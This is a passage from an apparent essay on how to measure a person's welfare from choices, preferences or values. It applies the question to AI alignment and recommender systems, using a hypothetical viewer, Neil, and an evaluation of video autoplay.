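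Edelman concedes that his method requires more introspection and eloquence than choosing does, and that its results are harder to verify. People can misreport why they chose something, as the shoppers did when they explained picking a pair of stockings. His questions have one advantage over asking only for reasons, because they also cover recent events. Someone who really looks for chances to be honest should be able to list several from the past month, including some she passed up. But the 2021 draft includes no data, and its appendix has only a placeholder where a sample interview should be.

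### The same dispute about AI systems

Researchers who train AI systems on people's choices face these questions too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the idea that a system serves a person well when it maximises the satisfaction of her preferences. They object that this treats preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context. When someone's preferences change or conflict, as Neil's do, it is unclear what the system should maximise. They accept the approach for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one good against another, and Joan's search for a flight is arguably one of these.

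Part of the problem is that the usual methods give each option a single score, so a system must rank the novel above the videos, below them or exactly equal to them. Equal scores don't describe uncertainty well. If the two were exactly equal for Neil, he would prefer a slightly better novel to the videos, but he would probably be just as unsure about that one.

One alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list is to give each option several scores. Suppose a novel scores 3 for absorption and 1 for ease, while the boat videos score 1 and 3. If the system ranks one option above another only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, it ranks neither the novel nor the videos above the other. An audiobook with scores of 3 and 2 ranks above the novel but not above the videos. The system could therefore suggest the audiobook instead of the printed novel without deciding how much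 ease matters to Neil.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have a general-purpose assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should help to negotiate, instead of matching preferences. This again invites the charge of paternalism, because if the negotiators agreed that good assistants get people to read more, Neil's own doubts would count for little. The standards could instead cover only how the assistant behaves, such as requiring it to ask him and not to exploit his tiredness, much as a librarian has duties to readers without having to improve their taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and a research agenda, so they leave much of this open.

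*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which would record both what a person chooses and why she cares about it. A ranking of her preferences would look the same whether she put her career before her relationships out of ambition or because others pressed her to. An assistant with a thicker model might learn that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy, and has little interest in living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues also criticise lists of principles written in ordinary language, such as those AI companies publish, because the lists don't specify what a value is.

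*Full-Stack Alignment* describes its approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Its agreement with the earlier papers is weak support, because Zhi-Xuan and Franklin worked on both it and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. *Full-Stack Alignment* also uses Edelman's own account of values as one of its examples of a thick model.

A more serious worry is that the proposal by Edelman and colleagues could give tastes too little weight. They want to distinguish values, such as love and responsibility, from "other signals", including tastes, fads and addictions. That would put Joan's liking for her records in the same group as a craving for cigarettes. Edelman and colleagues could reply that distinguishing a taste from a value doesn't make the taste worthless. But a system built on their proposal would still need a rule for how much a taste counts, or it would favour whatever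 people can explain.

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, make a similar argument about recommender systems. Researchers commonly say that these systems estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that this is a claim about welfare, and that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. The field relies on older economic ideas that decades of work in psychology and philosophy have undermined. Users may also not share the designers' idea of success. Uğurel and Yabe cite a study by Dokoupil and Peska in which users' perceptions of recommenders' goals differed substantially from what the systems optimise.

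A company could answer that it only predicts what Neil will watch and never promised to improve his life. That would be consistent, but it could then no longer cite his viewing as proof that it had helped him. It might do better to borrow from Sugden and say that it lets Neil find boat restorers he would never have heard of. To support this claim, it would have to measure what he can find and how easily he can leave, which it can't learn by predicting his next click.

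### What to measure in Neil's case

Suppose the service began playing videos automatically last year, and an evaluator wants to know whether this helped Neil. The evidence she should look at depends on her standard.

| Standard | What she should measure | What would count as help |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether he keeps automatic play when on and off are equally easy to pick | He keeps it |
| Considered preference | The same choice once he is rested and knows how it affects his evenings | He still keeps it, in several settings |
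| Bernheim and Rangel | His choice in each condition, with reasons for any she excludes | He never chooses against it in the conditions that remain |
| Hausman | His sleep, friendships and mood, and any informed, careful choices he makes for his own benefit | These improve, or such choices favour it |
| Sugden | What he can now do that he couldn't before, and how easily he can switch it off or leave | He gains options and loses none |
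| DesRoches | Whether he has a commitment to reading or anything else, and how many of 100 evenings fit it | More evenings fit his plan |
| Edelman | What he looks for in an evening, and whether he finds it in the videos | More of his evenings come from what he values |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Whether the service meets standards that users and others have agreed | It meets them |

She can collect much of this at once. With Neil's consent, the service could turn automatic play off on 50 of the next 100 evenings, chosen at random. She would record when he goes to bed, what he does, and how he rates each evening a week later. At the end, he would choose the setting. If he sleeps better without automatic play and chooses to leave it off, most of the standards lead to the same conclusion and she doesn't have to pick one.

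The results could also conflict if Neil reads on more evenings but enjoys them less. She should then report both results and say which standard she used for any overall verdict, so that a reader who rejects that standard can still use the measurements. If Neil still doesn't know which he prefers, she should record novels and boat videos as unranked rather than use his viewing hours to rank them.
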